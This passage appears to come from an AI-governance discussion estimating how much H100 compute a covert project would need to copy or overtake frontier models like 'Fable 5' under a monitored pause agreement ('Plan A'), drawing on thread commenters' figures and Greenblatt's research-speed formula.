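Copying a model takes even less compute if the project starts later. Nesov, replying to backslashN, supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then have cut this to 10²⁶. If efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, a project starting two years from now would need about 2,100 H100s to match Fable 5 in 180 days. At Patel and Han's slower rate, it would need about 5,100. Another reader of the thread, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that a pause under Plan A could not last as long as its authors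 expected.

Nesov is less worried because he focuses on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. By his figures, training a model as good as Fable 5.2 would still take more than 10²⁶ FLOP, even with the newer methods. A covert project's chips also limit how many copies of a finished model it can run. With 18,600 H100s, it could run only about 1% as many copies as OpenAI could have run on all its chips at the end of 2025.

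A project can copy only what somebody has already discovered. If an agreement kept all the monitored projects below some level of capability, a covert project would have to do its own experiments to go beyond that level, with about one sixty-sixth of the monitored projects' compute. By Greenblatt's formula, even with the same research labour, its methods would improve about 15% as fast as theirs, so it would need more than six years to match one year of their research. It would probably have much less labour, since AI agents need chips too.

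Plan A's estimate of more than a decade is therefore believable for a covert project trying to overtake everyone else, but much too long for one aiming only to match a model like Fable 5, whose developer already knows how to train it. If models at that level are dangerous, an agreement would have to account for almost every chip, and 18,600 H100s become a smaller share of the world's supply every year.
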